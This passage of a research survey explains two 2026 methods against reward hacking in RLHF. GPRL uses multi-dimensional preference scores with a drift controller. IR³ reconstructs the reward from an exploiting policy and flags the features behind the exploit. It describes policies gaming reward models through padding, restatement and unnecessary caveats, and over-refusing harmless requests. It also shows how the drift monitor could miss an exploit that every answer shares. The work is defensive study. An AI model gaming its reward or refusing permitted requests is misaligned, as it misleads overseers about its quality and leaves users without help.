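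CausalRM still trains the policy on one score. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, keep several learned scores separate until the policy update. Their method, GPRL, uses a General Preference Model, which represents each answer as k pairs of numbers and compares two answers separately on each pair. If (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) are one pair of numbers for answers 1 and 2, answer 1's lead on that dimension is

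b₁a₂ − a₁b₂.

Unlike a single Bradley-Terry score, this comparison can represent cyclic preferences. For example, if three answers lie at 240, 120 and 0 degrees on a circle, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

For each prompt, the policy generates eight answers. On each dimension, GPRL averages an answer's lead over the other seven, then subtracts the dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It adds up the results across dimensions to get the answer's advantage, then updates the policy as in GRPO. The normalisation prevents a dimension from dominating just because its scores are more spread out.

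A second mechanism detects when one dimension begins to dominate the reward. It calculates each dimension's share of the total variance between answers and measures the KL divergence of these shares from their starting values. If the divergence exceeds 0.2, the mechanism reduces the weights of dimensions whose shares have grown, raises the other weights and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For example, if three dimensions start with equal shares and move to 70%, 20% and 10%, the divergence is 0.30, and one correction changes their weights from 1 each to about 0.54, 1.02 and 1.44.

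Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with k = 3 and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. After three passes over the prompts, GPRL reached 56.5%. GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size, trained on the same preference data, was at 41.9%, down from an earlier peak. Using one dimension in GPRL gave 44.2%, and normalising all three dimensions together gave 52.3%, with longer answers. The drift controller's benefit appeared later in training.

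| Drift controller | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

The controller may not account for the whole difference. Without it, the measured drift was 0.11 at the end of the third pass, below the threshold of 0.2. Unless drift had briefly risen above the threshold before then, the controller would not have acted, yet the two runs already differed by 3.7 points. The evidence for the controller is stronger at the fifth pass, because drift had exceeded the threshold by then.

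Umer and colleagues acknowledge that GPRL can't recover a dimension its preference model hasn't learned, and that normalisation can amplify the model's existing biases. Normalisation also discards information about how much each dimension matters for a prompt. If eight answers differ greatly in accuracy but barely in tone, their normalised scores have the same spread on both dimensions.

The drift measure has a further weakness when every answer uses the same exploit. Suppose one learned dimension captured the use of "galactic" in short stories. Once every story contained the word, the stories would no longer differ on that dimension, so its share of the variance would fall. The controller would treat the dimension as neglected and increase its weight, and a rare story without the word would then lose even more reward. A monitor that also tracked each dimension's average level across training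 could detect this.

In a separate test, a controller with a threshold of 0.05 corrected too early, and the win rate was 52.4%, slightly below the 52.8% without any controller. Umer and colleagues attribute this to the controller undoing legitimate changes, since useful training also shifts variance towards the dimensions that matter for the prompts. The variance shares alone can't distinguish such a change from an exploit.

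### Tracing an exploit after training

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward from a policy that has already learned to exploit it. The method needs samples from the policy before and after RLHF, but not the original reward model. A new network learns to pick out the answer from the policy after RLHF in a set that also contains four answers from the earlier policy. The network's score then serves as a reward that could have produced the change. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed reward ranked between 84% and 88% of answer pairs in the same order as the original.

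A sparse autoencoder then splits this score into contributions from individual features. To find the ones responsible for an exploit, Beigi and colleagues collect examples of exploitative answers and calculate a *hacking index* for each feature:

(average contribution in exploitative answers − average contribution in general) / standard deviation in general.

They flag a feature if its index is above 2 and it raises the reward in the exploitative answers. Suppose a feature for restating the question normally contributes 0.10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.15, but contributes 0.55 in the exploitative answers. Its index is 3, so they flag it. A helpfulness feature that normally contributes 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and contributes 1.2 in the exploitative answers has an index of only 0.25, so they don't flag it even though it adds more to the score.

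For exploits involving length, this procedure flagged 22 features, in groups such as restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. The researchers then tried four repairs. The first three were retraining the policy on the unflagged part of the reward, subtracting the flagged part as a penalty, and limiting the flagged part. The fourth avoids reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on its own best answers with little flagged reward. It achieved about 80% of the improvement with half the compute.

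| Training | Gold score | Proxy minus gold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| With a KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Unflagged features only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features subtracted | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The first two columns of results come from a test with a gold model, and the last two from a test of excessive caution. In the second test, subtracting the flagged features made the policy refuse far fewer harmless requests without making it less likely to refuse harmful ones. This directly addresses the worry about losing useful signals, because the flagged features included refusal phrases that are appropriate in some answers. General capabilities stayed within 3% of the original policy's.

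The hacking index could still flag harmless features. It compares exploitative answers with answers in general, so if most of the exploitative ones were unnecessary refusals of medical questions, a feature for medical vocabulary might also exceed the threshold. Comparing exploitative and acceptable answers to the same prompts would control for the topic.

The method's main limitation is that it can't flag an exploit that is absent from its labelled examples. Beigi and colleagues estimate that it needs about 100 to 500 examples of an exploit, and acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what the exploit looks like. The index can still break a known problem, such as excessive length, into more specific features that nobody had listed.
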